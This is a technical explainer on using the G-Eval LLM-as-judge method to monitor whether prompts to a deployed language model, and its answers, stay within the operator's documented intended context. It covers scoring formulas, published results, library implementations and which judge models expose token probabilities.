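# Using G-Eval to Check Whether a Deployed Language Model Stays Within Its Intended Context

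## What it means for a deployed model to stay within its intended context

G-Eval is a method for scoring text with a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A person describes the quality to look for, such as coherence, and the model scores the text on it. Yang Liu and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 to grade machine-written text such as summaries and dialogue. Companies that run a language model for one purpose want to know whether people keep to that purpose, and G-Eval can also help check this. *GAF-Guard* (Tirupathi, Salwala and colleagues, 2025) uses G-Eval to score how well users' requests fit that purpose, as part of a monitoring system for deployed models.

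The *intended context* of a deployed system is the set of users, tasks and subjects that its operator built it for and has put in writing. The operator is whoever runs the system and is responsible for it, such as a bank, a hospital or a software company. A prompt is the text a user sends, and an *out-of-context prompt* is one that falls outside the intended context, whether or not it could cause harm.

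### Why an operator wants this measured

An operator who deploys a general language model for coding help adds a label and perhaps a few paragraphs of instructions, but the model keeps its other abilities. It can still write a sonnet, explain a rash, translate a lease or plan a holiday, whereas a payroll program can do only what its developers wrote code for.

Suppose a model is deployed for coding help. Its risk assessment covers that use, its tests consist of coding questions, and its approval is based on those tests. None of this applies when a user asks about a rash. The model's answer may be excellent, but the operator has no evidence either way.

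The risks of a model depend heavily on how it is used. Tirupathi and colleagues take two examples from an earlier policy review. A model used in law enforcement carries different risks from one used in a school, and a chatbot for internal office work carries different risks from one that deals with patients. They also compare three lists of the risks of generative AI in software development, from McKinsey, the Mindforge consortium, and UK Finance with Accenture. All three include security threats and infringement of intellectual property. Only the Mindforge list includes hallucination, in which a model presents made-up information as fact, and only the UK Finance list includes environmental impact. Since lists for the same use differ this much, a list of risks for coding is a poor guide to the risks of answering medical questions.

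More testing before release would narrow the gap but not close it. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give several reasons in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Testers mostly work in controlled settings, which leave out the variety of real use. The same input can produce different outputs, and organisations use systems in new or changing contexts after testing. The report draws on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers, and it sorts monitoring into six categories. Checking for out-of-context use fits best under "functionality monitoring", which covers whether a system continues to work as intended. Rao and colleagues also found that best practices, validated methods and even a common terminology are still at an early stage, so an operator will probably not find a standard procedure.

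Out-of-context use is also worth measuring for practical reasons. It costs money, and steady requests for private letters may just mean that staff want a writing tool and don't have one.

### Writing the intended context down

An operator has to state a model's purpose before anyone can measure departures from it. Tirupathi and colleagues start from a questionnaire that includes questions about the AI's task and its intended users. Those are sensible first questions, but they leave too much open. A task such as "answering questions" could cover any subject, so the operator should also list the intended subjects. It also helps to list exclusions, which are related uses that a reader might assume the operator meant to allow.

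Take an assistant that a company provides for its own software developers. The operator might write:

- **Users:** software developers who work for the company.
- **Tasks:** writing, explaining, debugging, testing and reviewing code; writing technical documentation.
- **Subjects:** the programming languages, databases and development tools that the company uses.
- **Exclusions:** personal correspondence; legal, medical or financial advice.

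Now suppose these four prompts arrive in one morning.

| Prompt | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Why does this database query return duplicate rows? | In context | Debugging, on a listed subject |
| Write a letter to my landlord about the broken heating. | Out of context | Personal correspondence |
| Help me write a tactful reply to this code reviewer. | Borderline | Part of a code review, but the help is with tact |
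| Which laptop should I buy for programming? | Borderline | A developer's tool, but the help is with shopping |

The last two cases are hard to judge because the statement is unclear about whether "reviewing code" includes the conversation around a review and whether "development tools" includes a laptop. Two sensible colleagues could read the same four lines and disagree. The operator should settle each case with one more sentence before anyone scores anything, because until then there is no right answer to check a score against.

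The line about users poses a different problem, since a prompt seldom shows who typed it. Someone in marketing who asks about duplicate rows sends the same words a developer would. Logins and permissions can keep that person out, which a score based on the text alone can't do.

The operator must also choose how broadly to define the intended context. If the definition is "help staff with their work", almost nothing will count as out of context, so the measurement will be reassuring but useless. If it names only three programming languages, G-Eval will flag perfectly good work in a fourth.

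### Official versions of the idea

The EU's AI Act has a concept similar to intended context, called "intended purpose". The European Commission's *Article 3* defines it as the use that the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as set out in the instructions, technical documentation and sales materials, including advertisements. The landlord letter would probably be "reasonably foreseeable misuse", the Act's term for use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour, even if the use is innocent. The amendments of 2026 didn't change either definition, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows. Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, providers of high-risk systems must also collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's lifetime, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. The European Union's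 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. A coding assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk, so its operator would be monitoring by choice. The American counterpart, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, is voluntary for everyone. Its central part, the *AI RMF Core* (2023), uses the term "context of use". Organisations that follow it document a system's purposes, users and settings, define its tasks and specify its scope. They then monitor its behaviour in production and keep the means to switch it off if the results are inconsistent with intended use. In December 2026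 NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment.

### Prompt, answer and harm

An operator needs to ask separately whether the prompt is in context, whether the answer is in context, and whether either is harmful. People who discuss this kind of monitoring often treat these as one question.

Suppose a developer asks a software development assistant for a poem about autumn. The prompt is harmless but out of context, and a poem in reply would be out of context too. If the assistant instead replies that it only helps with software development, its answer is in context and is what the operator wants. An operator who scored only answers would then see nothing unusual even if half the staff were asking for poems, while one who scored only prompts would worry about an assistant that was working correctly. *A State-of-the-practice Release-readiness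 Checklist for Generative AI-based Software Products* (Patel, Boucher and colleagues, 2024), which draws on 65 industry sources such as company blogs and conference material, lists the two checks separately. One compares the prompts an operator expected with the prompts that arrive, and the other checks that answers stay on predefined topics.

A prompt can be within the intended context and still be harmful. If a developer asks for code that secretly records colleagues' passwords, the prompt is about software and the task is on the list. A harm filter should catch it, but it may well pass a context check, which is not a fault in the context score because the score measures only relevance to the intended use. Tirupathi and colleagues use a model called Granite Guardian to detect harm and other risks in prompts and answers, and a separate detector for relevance to the intended use.

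An answer can be in context and still be wrong, as when the assistant blames the duplicate rows on the wrong part of the query. Operators need other tests to check correctness.

The word "context" can be confusing because in evaluation software it often means a data field, or documents that a program has fetched and added to the prompt for the model to draw on. Patel and colleagues mostly use it for fetched documents, for instance when they recommend using a second language model to check the relevance of the context. A good result on that check means the documents suited the question, so a landlord letter would pass if the right page of tenancy law were attached. In Tirupathi and colleagues' set-up, the "context" field holds the intended use, and the user's prompt apparently goes into a field called "actual output", a name that usually refers to the model's answer. It is sensible to check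 what the fields contained before relying on a chart of "context scores".

### Why a language model does the judging

Busy systems receive thousands of prompts a day. People can carefully read only a sample, so operators look for an automatic method.

The best-known of the older automatic measures, BLEU and ROUGE, are a poor fit. They count the words and short phrases that a text shares with a reference text, usually one written by a person. This makes some sense for translation or summarisation, where Patel and colleagues point out that references exist, but there is no reference text for what a user was supposed to ask. An operator could instead compare each prompt with the statement of intended context, but a good database question such as "Why am I getting every customer twice?" has no words in common with the developer assistant's statement.

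Keyword lists reject some requests that belong in the intended context and accept some that don't. Suppose the list contains "database", "code" and "programming". The question about customers fails because it contains none of these words, while a letter to a landlord about the door code passes. The laptop question also passes, though no one has decided whether it should. Adding words to the list fixes some of these errors but creates others, since the same words appear in requests for quite different kinds of help.

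Whether a prompt falls within the intended context depends on the help the person wants, which language models are good at inferring from ordinary wording. An *LLM judge* is a language model that an operator uses to score or classify text from a person or another model. In the simplest setup, the operator gives the judge the statement of intended context and one prompt, and asks for a score, for example from 0 (plainly outside) to 10 (plainly inside). The same judge can score answers if the operator changes the question. G-Eval is one method for doing this. It gives the judge written steps to follow and, where the software allows it, produces a score that reflects the judge's uncertainty between neighbouring numbers.

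The judge can still be wrong. According to the G-Eval entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the method's scores agree with human judgement better than BLEU or ROUGE scores do, but relying on a language model also introduces arbitrariness and bias. Liu and colleagues made their original comparisons on tasks such as summarisation and dialogue, which are quite different from deciding whether a laptop is a development tool. It seems safest to treat the judge as a measuring instrument that nobody has yet calibrated for this job. The operator still has to find out how often a score such as 3 is wrong.

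### Drift

Operators mostly care about change over time, which they call drift, rather than a single case such as one landlord letter. *Prompt drift* is a change in how closely users' prompts keep to the intended context. *Output drift* is the same kind of change in the model's answers. *Judge drift* is a change in how well the judge's scores agree with people's decisions on the same items, because either the judge or the cases have changed.

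Prompt drift is easy to confuse with a change in the judge model. Suppose the average score for prompts to the developer assistant falls in March. The sales team may have gained access and started asking for help with letters, which would be prompt drift. Or the judge model's supplier may have replaced it with a version that gives lower scores to questions about laptops, while the developers are still asking what they asked in February. The chart would look the same in both cases, so someone has to read a batch of the prompts and label them by hand to tell which happened.

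## How G-Eval turns a written criterion into a score

Each point on a chart of context scores averages many individual scores, all of which G-Eval produces in the same way. Someone writes a criterion, a language model expands it into a few instructions, and the judge fills in a one-line form for each item. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the coherence of news summaries. An operator who wants context scores changes only the wording of the prompt.

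### The prompt

The prompt opens with a task introduction. For summaries, Liu and colleagues tell the judge that it will get one summary of a news article and has to rate it on one metric. The criterion follows, with the name of the quality, the range of scores and a description. Coherence, for example, is scored from 1 to 5, and a good summary builds from sentence to sentence instead of just collecting related facts.

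A model then writes the *evaluation steps*. The operator sends it the introduction and the criterion with the line "Evaluation Steps:" at the end, and the model continues with a numbered list. For coherence it produced three steps:

1. Read the article and identify its topic and key points.
2. Compare the summary with the article, checking that it covers those points and presents them in a clear, logical order.
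3. Give a score from 1 to 5.

The second step goes beyond the criterion because covering the key points is closer to relevance, which the human raters scored separately. Generated steps can change a criterion's meaning in this way, so someone should read them before using them.

Liu and colleagues call the steps a "chain of thought", which is confusing because the term usually refers to reasoning that a model writes while working on a particular problem. In G-Eval, the model writes the steps once from the criterion, before it sees any item. The operator pastes them into every prompt, and the judge doesn't have to write any reasoning about the item. The published prompt for rating how engaging a reply is includes a step that calls for a brief explanation, but the form at the end has room only for a score.

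The prompt ends with the item to be scored and the form. For a summary, these are the article, the summary, the words "Evaluation Form (scores ONLY)" and then "Coherence:", after which the judge should write a digit. To check intended context, an operator could put the statement of intended context where the article goes and the user's prompt where the summary goes.

### From probabilities to a score

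The simplest way to get a score is to take the digit the judge writes. Liu and colleagues found two problems with this. On some tasks one digit dominates, such as 3 on a 1–5 scale, so the scores hardly vary and can't track human ratings. The models also tend to give whole numbers even when prompted for decimals, which produces ties. In the main test set, each article has sixteen summaries. With only five possible scores, at least 18 of the 120 pairs of summaries must tie, however good the judge is.

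Their remedy uses information that the written digit leaves out. Before a language model writes anything, it computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. With no randomness in the choice, the model writes the token with the highest probability. G-Eval takes the probabilities of all the allowed scores and averages the scores with those weights:

score = Σ p(s) × s

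Here *s* stands for each allowed score in turn, *p(s)* is the probability that the judge gives it, and Σ means "add these up". Suppose a judge scores how well a user's prompt fits the intended context, from 1 (plainly outside) to 5 (plainly inside), with these probabilities:

| Score | Probability | Score × probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
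| 5 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | **3.70** |

The most likely digit is 4, but the weighted score is 3.70. A second prompt with probabilities of 0, 0.05, 0.15, 0.45 and 0.35 would also get a 4 from a judge that writes a single digit. The second prompt's weighted score is 4.10, so the two prompts no longer tie.

Weighting helps less when one digit dominates the judge's scores. If the judge puts 99% of its probability on 3 for every prompt, all the weighted scores on a 1-to-5 scale lie between 2.98 and 3.02. The order of those scores may still be informative, but a chart of their averages would look flat.

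The formula also assumes that the probabilities of the allowed scores add up to 1. They often add up to less, because the model gives some probability to other tokens, such as a space or the word "The". If the five digits in the table had only 90% of the total probability, in the same proportions, the formula would give 3.33. Dividing by 0.90 brings it back to 3.70. The published formula doesn't include this division, so anyone writing their own version should add it.

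GPT-4, the stronger of the two OpenAI models in the original tests, didn't output token probabilities at the time. Liu and colleagues therefore requested each score 20 times at a temperature of 1, which lets the model's output vary between runs, and used the fraction of runs that returned each score as its probability. This adds some noise. With the probabilities in the table, an average of 20 samples would typically differ from 3.70 by about 0.25.

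### What the average hides

Very different probabilities can give the same weighted score. Suppose a developer asks the coding assistant to fix a database query and also to write a letter to the landlord. Half of the request is in context, and a judge might put all its probability on a score of 3.

The prompt "Which laptop should I buy for programming?" deserves a 5 if a laptop counts as a development tool and a 1 if it doesn't. If the operator still hasn't decided whether it counts, a judge could split its probability evenly between the two scores, and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 is also 3.0. The operator would want to treat the two prompts differently, because the first is a mixed request and the second is a sign that the statement of intended context needs another sentence.

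Recording the spread of the probabilities along with the score distinguishes the two cases. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, the square root of Σ p(s) × (s − score)². It is 0 for the certain 3, 2 for the even split and 1.1 for the example in the table.

A wide spread is a reason to look at a prompt, but it isn't a reliable measure of doubt. A probability of 0.40 on the digit 4 doesn't mean that four in ten people would choose 4. Nobody has shown that the probabilities for context scores match people's choices, and an operator can find out only by collecting people's decisions on the same prompts.

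### The original tests

Liu and colleagues tested G-Eval on three collections of texts that people had already rated. Chiang and Lee (2023) reran parts of the work and give the sizes of two of the collections in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*. SummEval has 100 news articles with 16 summaries each, and its raters scored coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Topical-Chat has 360 replies from 60 conversations, rated for qualities such as naturalness and engagingness. The third collection, QAGS, tests whether a summary contradicts its source or adds things that aren't in it.

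The main measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two rankings. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For SummEval, the correlation is computed between the G-Eval scores and human ratings of each article's 16 summaries, then averaged over the articles.

| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat | QAGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L (word overlap) | 0.165 | 0.244 | 0.156 |
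| UniEval (a smaller model trained to evaluate text) | 0.474 | 0.417 | 0.575 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.401 | 0.585 | 0.461 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.514 | 0.588 | 0.611 |

*Average Spearman correlation with human ratings, 2023.*

G-Eval with GPT-4 came first on all three collections, a strong result for 2023. The judge model mattered a great deal, since with GPT-3.5 the method did worse than UniEval on two of the three. The QAGS result is also weak evidence about G-Eval's particular design, because the published example prompt for that kind of test is a plain question about factual inconsistency, with no evaluation steps. In a separate experiment, G-Eval scored GPT-3.5's summaries above human-written ones even where people preferred the human ones.

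Liu and colleagues then ran an ablation on SummEval with GPT-4, removing parts of the method to see how much each contributed.

| Version | Spearman | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.514 | 0.418 |
| Without the generated steps | 0.500 | 0.407 |
| Without weighting | 0.502 | 0.446 |
| Bare prompt | 0.479 | 0.377 |

The steps and the weighting, G-Eval's two innovations, each added a little over 0.01 to the Spearman correlation. The human-written introduction and criterion contributed more. The version with them but without the steps had a correlation 0.021 higher than the bare prompt, which only told GPT-4 to score the summary from 1 to 5 on a named quality.

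These averages aren't quite right. They should be the means of the four qualities' results in the same table, which are 0.536 for the full method, 0.520 without steps, 0.519 without weighting and 0.465 for the bare prompt. A late revision may explain part of the difference. *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) includes results from an earlier version, where the figure for fluency is 0.455. The conference paper gives 0.506 for fluency but still reports an average of 0.514. The corrected averages make the written introduction and criterion look even more important, with a gain of about 0.055 compared with 0.016 for each of the other two parts.

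The test of weighting with GPT-4 was also rather indirect, because the probability of each score was estimated from how often it appeared in 20 samples. With GPT-3.5, weighting raised the average Spearman correlation from 0.346 to 0.401, a much larger gain than with GPT-4.

### Why Kendall's tau fell

Weighting raised Spearman's correlation but lowered Kendall's tau, another measure of agreement between rankings. Tau compares items two at a time. In the version that statistical software usually computes, called tau-b, it is

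tau = (C − D) / √((N − T₁) × (N − T₂))

where C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, D the number they put in opposite orders, N the number of all pairs, and T₁ and T₂ the numbers of pairs that tie in each ranking. A tie adds nothing to C or D, and it also makes the denominator smaller.

Suppose people rank six summaries from worst to best without ties, and a judge that writes single digits gives the worst three a 3 and the best three a 4. Of the 15 pairs, the judge puts nine in the right order, puts none in the wrong order and ties six. Tau is 9 / √(9 × 15), or 0.77.

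With weighting, the same six summaries get 3.1, 3.3, 3.2, 3.7, 3.9 and 3.8. Four of the six tied pairs are now in the right order and two are in the wrong order, which is better than guessing. But tau falls to (13 − 2) / 15, or 0.73, while Spearman's correlation rises from 0.88 to 0.89.

Liu and colleagues give the same explanation for their result, and it is plausible. But the value of weighting remains unsettled, because one measure rose by 0.012 and the other fell by 0.028. Later researchers have tested weighting more directly by taking the pairs that tie on whole numbers and checking how often the weighted scores put them in the right order.

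### What a correlation of 0.5 means for one item

A correlation of 0.514 can be useful for comparing two summarisation systems over hundreds of articles. It says much less about a single summary.

Someone who knew nothing about an article's 16 summaries and guessed that each ranked in the middle would typically be off by 4.6 places. The best straight-line prediction from G-Eval's ranking reduces the typical error to about 4.0 places, an improvement of only 14%.

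If there are no ties, Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A tau of 0.418 therefore means that the judge orders about 71% of pairs correctly and 29% incorrectly, while random ordering would get 50% right on average.

Correlation also doesn't measure whether scores are too high or too low overall. If a judge scored every prompt one point too low, its correlation with people's ratings would stay the same, but many more prompts would fall below a fixed cut-off. The SummEval figure measures how well G-Eval ranks summaries of the same article, whereas a coding assistant's prompts may have nothing in common. An operator therefore can't turn 0.514 into a rate of false alarms.

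An average over thousands of prompts is more dependable than a single score because random errors largely cancel out, but averaging doesn't remove errors that all go in the same direction.

### Later tests of the generated steps

Chiang and Lee tested the steps again with ChatGPT as the judge, and the results were mixed. On SummEval the steps improved agreement with people on coherence, consistency and relevance, but reduced it on fluency. Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves and not just their order, rose from 0.344 to 0.450 for coherence and fell from 0.361 to 0.319 for fluency. On Topical-Chat the steps made no significant difference to three of the four qualities and made the fourth worse. Chiang and Lee suggest that the generated steps don't reliably help because they often just paraphrase the criterion.

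They also ran the published code on the GPT-4 responses released with it and got correlations quite different from those in the original paper. The released fluency prompt used a 1–3 scale, although the human raters had used 1–5, and the released fluency results came from a prompt without generated steps. The original finding that the steps helped fluency most is therefore doubtful.

Improving the criterion itself seems to help more. Liu, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 draft scoring criteria from examples that experts had rated, kept the drafts whose scores agreed best with the experts', and had GPT-4 revise them. With one call per summary and no weighting, the resulting criteria gave an average Spearman correlation of 0.529 on SummEval, compared with 0.493 for GPT-4 without any criterion. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) found a larger effect with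 a newer judge, GPT-4o, whose correlation with human scores fell from 0.666 to 0.591 when the evaluation criteria were removed.

So the claim that generated steps improve the scores hasn't held up as a general rule. The steps take little computation, since the model writes them only once, and they may show an operator how the model interprets a criterion. But there is no good reason to expect them to make up for a vague criterion.

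### Later tests of weighting

The evidence for weighting is better. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the weighted average with the most likely score across four judge models, two test sets and several ways of asking the question. The weighted average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases.

Their results for scoring one text at a time are the closest to G-Eval. The judge scored two responses separately on a scale of 1 to 9, and the researchers checked whether the preferred response got the higher score. On the RewardBench test set, weighting raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model.

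Wang and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's most likely score was the same for both responses in 17% of pairs, and Llama's in 35%. In these ties, the weighted average was higher for the right response 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. The small differences that weighting reveals are therefore mostly real, which supports the 2023 explanation of the fall in tau.

Ties are common with other judges too. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models rate pairs of responses and found that whole-number ratings bunched near the top of the scale. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave both responses the same rating in about 42% of pairs on a 1–5 scale and about 27% on a 1–10 scale. Weighted scores matched or outperformed whole-number ratings from 1 to 10, improving average accuracy by up to five percentage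 points.

Averaging several sampled scores also works when a model's probabilities aren't available. Yamauchi and colleagues took five samples from GPT-4o for each item. The mean had a correlation of 0.666 with human scores, compared with 0.648 for the median, 0.647 for the most frequent score and 0.635 for a single score with no randomness. Averaging only helps if the samples vary. When Chiang and Lee lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3, G-Eval's correlation for coherence fell from 0.450 to 0.356, presumably because the samples became more alike.

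Most of these tests concern the quality of a text, which is quite different from whether a model stays within its intended context. *Judging It, Washing It* (2025) comes a little closer because it uses scores to separate two groups, the climate disclosures of companies on an "A-List" and those of other companies. Weighting by token probabilities improved the overall separation.

In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) tested six small judge models on five score ranges, from 1–3 up to 1–100. In most runs, probability-weighted scores agreed better with human ratings than the most likely scores did. Each range did best for at least one combination of model and test set.

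They also trained a small program to combine the outputs of the six judges, which gives a rough idea of how much information an average leaves out. The program reached an average Spearman correlation of 0.263 using only the most likely scores, 0.310 using only the weighted scores, and 0.367 using both. The most likely score is evidently worth storing alongside the weighted one.

Weighting can also fail completely. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, ran G-Eval's own SummEval prompts on seven open-weight models and read the next-token probabilities at the point where the score should appear. A score digit was not the most likely token in any of the 44,800 cases.

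The cause was a missing space after "Coherence:" at the end of the prompt, so the models tended to produce a space before the digit. In Qwen3-4B, the five digits together typically had about 0.001% of the probability. Scaling such small probabilities up until they add to 1 still gives a score that looks normal. The scores' correlations with human ratings ranged from −0.06 to 0.63, depending on the model and the quality. Adding the space and scoring the digits again improved the correlation in 19 of 28 comparisons and worsened it in the other nine.

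A model may also not follow the prompt at all. Girrbach and colleagues got no usable weighted scores from Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically as a judge. Wang and colleagues got good ones from the same model with a different prompt, and weighting raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 66.0% to 75.2%. An operator therefore has to check that weighting works for the model with the exact prompt in use.

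The original claim about weighting has held, provided that the judge is about to write a score. The gains are usually modest for strong judges and larger for weak ones. But weighting doesn't correct a judge's bias towards certain scores. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) uses the weighted sum as its ordinary score and then tries to remove the remaining bias.

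### Whether the judge should reason first

G-Eval's form doesn't let the model write any reasoning about the item. Chiang and Lee thought this was a mistake. When ChatGPT analysed a summary before rating it, the correlation with human ratings of coherence was 0.635, against 0.450 for G-Eval's format. The correlation also rose, to 0.557, when ChatGPT gave the rating first and explained it afterwards. A model writes from left to right, so an explanation can't affect a score that comes before it. Some of the gain must therefore have come from the wording of the prompt rather than from reasoning.

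Newer judges seem to benefit less from reasoning. Yamauchi and colleagues found that GPT-4o's correlation was almost the same with reasoning (0.666) as without it (0.664) when the prompt included clear criteria and a reference answer. When they removed the criteria and the reference answer, reasoning raised the correlation from 0.422 to 0.487. Reasoning apparently makes up for some of what the prompt leaves out, which is one more reason to write the statement of intended context carefully.

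Reasoning can even make scores less accurate when the operator also uses weighting. Wang and colleagues found that it did so in 30 of 40 cases. Once a model has written an argument for a score, it puts most of its probability on that score, which leaves little to average. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, reasoning cut the average standard deviation from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy fell only slightly for GPT-4o, from 88.0% to 87.4%, but it fell by 6.6 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B. However, the smaller models relied heavily on reasoning when they had to say which of two texts was better.

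However, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judgments became less consistent without reasoning, mostly for weaker models. It measured whether a judge's outputs were consistent with each other, for example whether its scores for two answers matched its choice between them. A judge can be consistent and still differ from human judgments, so this finding contradicts the other results less directly than it seems to.

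Many current models reason before they answer even if the prompt doesn't call for it, and the operator can often choose only how much. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared low and medium reasoning effort in ten such models, which judged whether answers to 600 difficult questions were correct. Lower effort changed neither their accuracy nor their tendency to accept wrong answers. But the judges were given the correct answers and were right 96.5% of the time on average, so extra reasoning had little room to help. Deciding whether a laptop is a development tool is less clear-cut. An operator with a reasoning model could try both settings on the same labelled prompts, and should also check the spread of the scores, since weighting adds very little if nearly all the probability is on one digit.

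## Getting a G-Eval score from current models and software

Most operators will get G-Eval from a software library instead of writing their own code. Several libraries offer a metric called G-Eval, but they calculate different things. Many current judge models also don't provide the token probabilities that the original method needs.

### What the libraries calculate

DeepEval is an open-source testing library from the company Confident AI. The operator gives it either a criterion or a list of evaluation steps, but not both. According to Confident AI, the judge scores the text from 0 to 10, and the software divides the weighted average by 10. By default, a result of 0.5 or more passes.

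If the operator supplies only a criterion, the judge writes new steps on every run, which DeepEval's documentation gives as the usual reason for inconsistent scores. This is a particular problem for monitoring. If the judge's steps include checking for legal advice on Monday but not on Tuesday, legal questions will tend to score higher on Tuesday, and averaging over thousands of prompts won't remove the error because the same steps apply to all of them. Confident AI recommends starting with a short criterion, reading the steps the judge writes, and supplying those steps from then on.

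DeepEval's prompt also leaves out the criterion, which the original prompt by Liu and colleagues gives the judge along with the steps. DeepEval uses the criterion only to generate the steps, so if the steps omit an exclusion, the judge may never receive it. The operator should therefore put the full statement of intended context into the steps or into one of the data fields that the judge receives.

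Comet's Opik library also uses a 0–10 scale and converts the result to 0–1. One version of Comet's guide to G-Eval in Opik describes a weighted average based on the 20 most likely tokens, while another gives the number as ten.

Kiln, another evaluation tool, has the judge work through the steps in writing before giving a score. The software then looks up the ten most likely tokens at the position of the score, keeps those that are valid scores, and divides their probabilities by the total, a correction that the published formula leaves out. Kiln accepts only scores from 1 to 5 and the words "pass", "fail" and "critical".

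The code in Kiln's online reference gives "fail" a value of 0, but at one point it treats 0 as a missing score. As a result, the program stops with an error when the judge writes "fail" in G-Eval mode. An operator who skipped these errors would lose the prompts that the judge had found to be out of context.

Pydantic Evals, from the software company Pydantic, does not weight the score. According to Pydantic's *Standard Quality Metrics*, the operator writes the steps, and the judge returns its reasoning and a whole-number score. Pydantic says this gives up "a small amount of correlation with human judgment" in exchange for working with any provider.

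| Version | Who writes the steps | Written reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original G-Eval | A model, once | None | Weighted average, usually from 1 to 5 |
| DeepEval | A model on each run, unless the operator supplies them | A reason comes with the score | Weighted average from 0 to 10, divided by 10 |
| Opik | A model | None | Weighted average from 0 to 10, divided by 10 |
| Kiln | Stored with the evaluation's settings | Before the score | Weighted average over valid scores |
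| Pydantic Evals | The operator | Comes with the score | Whole number on a chosen scale |

Scores from different libraries are therefore not interchangeable, even after conversion to the same range. The conversion can also be done incorrectly. A score of 3.7 on a 1–5 scale corresponds to (3.7 − 1) / 4, or 0.675, on a 0–1 scale. Dividing by 5 instead gives 0.74, and would give a prompt with the lowest score, 1, a converted score of 0.2 instead of 0.

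Confident AI claims that its G-Eval has "human-like accuracy" and that scores vary by only ±0.02 over ten or more runs. It doesn't say which judge model, criterion or texts it used to measure that variation, so an operator can't assume that context scores will be as stable.

### Which judge models provide probabilities

Software developers usually call token probabilities "logprobs", because providers supply them as logarithms. In late 2026 the position was roughly as follows.

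| Judge model | Token probabilities | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Not adjustable |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Adjustable only with reasoning off |
| Claude 4.7 and later, through Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface | No | Fixed at 1 |
| Gemini 3 models | No | Google advises against setting it |
| Open-weight models that the operator runs | Yes | Adjustable |

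The rows for OpenAI's models follow from OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. Developers have to remove the probability and temperature settings from any request unless the reasoning effort is "none", which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer. OpenAI says the available effort levels depend on the model, so operators have to check them for newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

Even when a model offers token probabilities, requests for them may fail. In an OpenAI forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users tested several older models with reasoning off. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all returned the probability of the token they had written, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 produced a server error when a user asked for two or more of the most likely tokens. Another user later got 20 tokens from GPT-5.4 but still got an error from GPT-5.4 mini. G-Eval needs the probabilities of several possible scores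 to compute its weighted average, so the probability of the written score alone is not enough.

DeepEval's default judge is GPT-5.4, so its weighting could have failed during that period. Opik's default is GPT-5 nano, and a user in the same thread reports that requests for probabilities fail with models in the original GPT-5 series. If so, Opik can't calculate its weighted average with its default judge.

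A missing probability doesn't always cause an error. Anthropic has an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models use Claude. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists requests for probabilities as "ignored" and the response field for them as always empty. A library that falls back on the written digit would still produce a normal-looking chart, and the operator might never notice that the scores were no longer weighted by probability.

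Google has offered token probabilities and then withdrawn them. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) announced them for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash didn't return them, and was told that this was intended and applied to all 3.X models. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, another user reports that the feature worked until one day it produced an error. The reply to J_Kvt covers only the 3.X models, so anyone who plans to use Gemini 4 as a judge should test whether it returns probabilities.

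J_Kvt could still get probabilities from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. But Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* shows that Google has sent requests for that model to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite since 1 December 2026. An operator who had chosen the older model for its probabilities would now have a different judge and probably no probabilities. In November, Google also released Gemini Decision 1, a model for yes-or-no, category and rubric decisions. Google calls these decisions "calibrated", which would be valuable if it held for context checks. However, the model would replace G-Eval and would need its own tests.

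The most dependable source of probabilities is an open-weight model, which an operator can download and run. The operator can then use software to read the probability of every token, as Guo and colleagues did for seven such models, and the supplier can't replace the model without the operator's knowledge.

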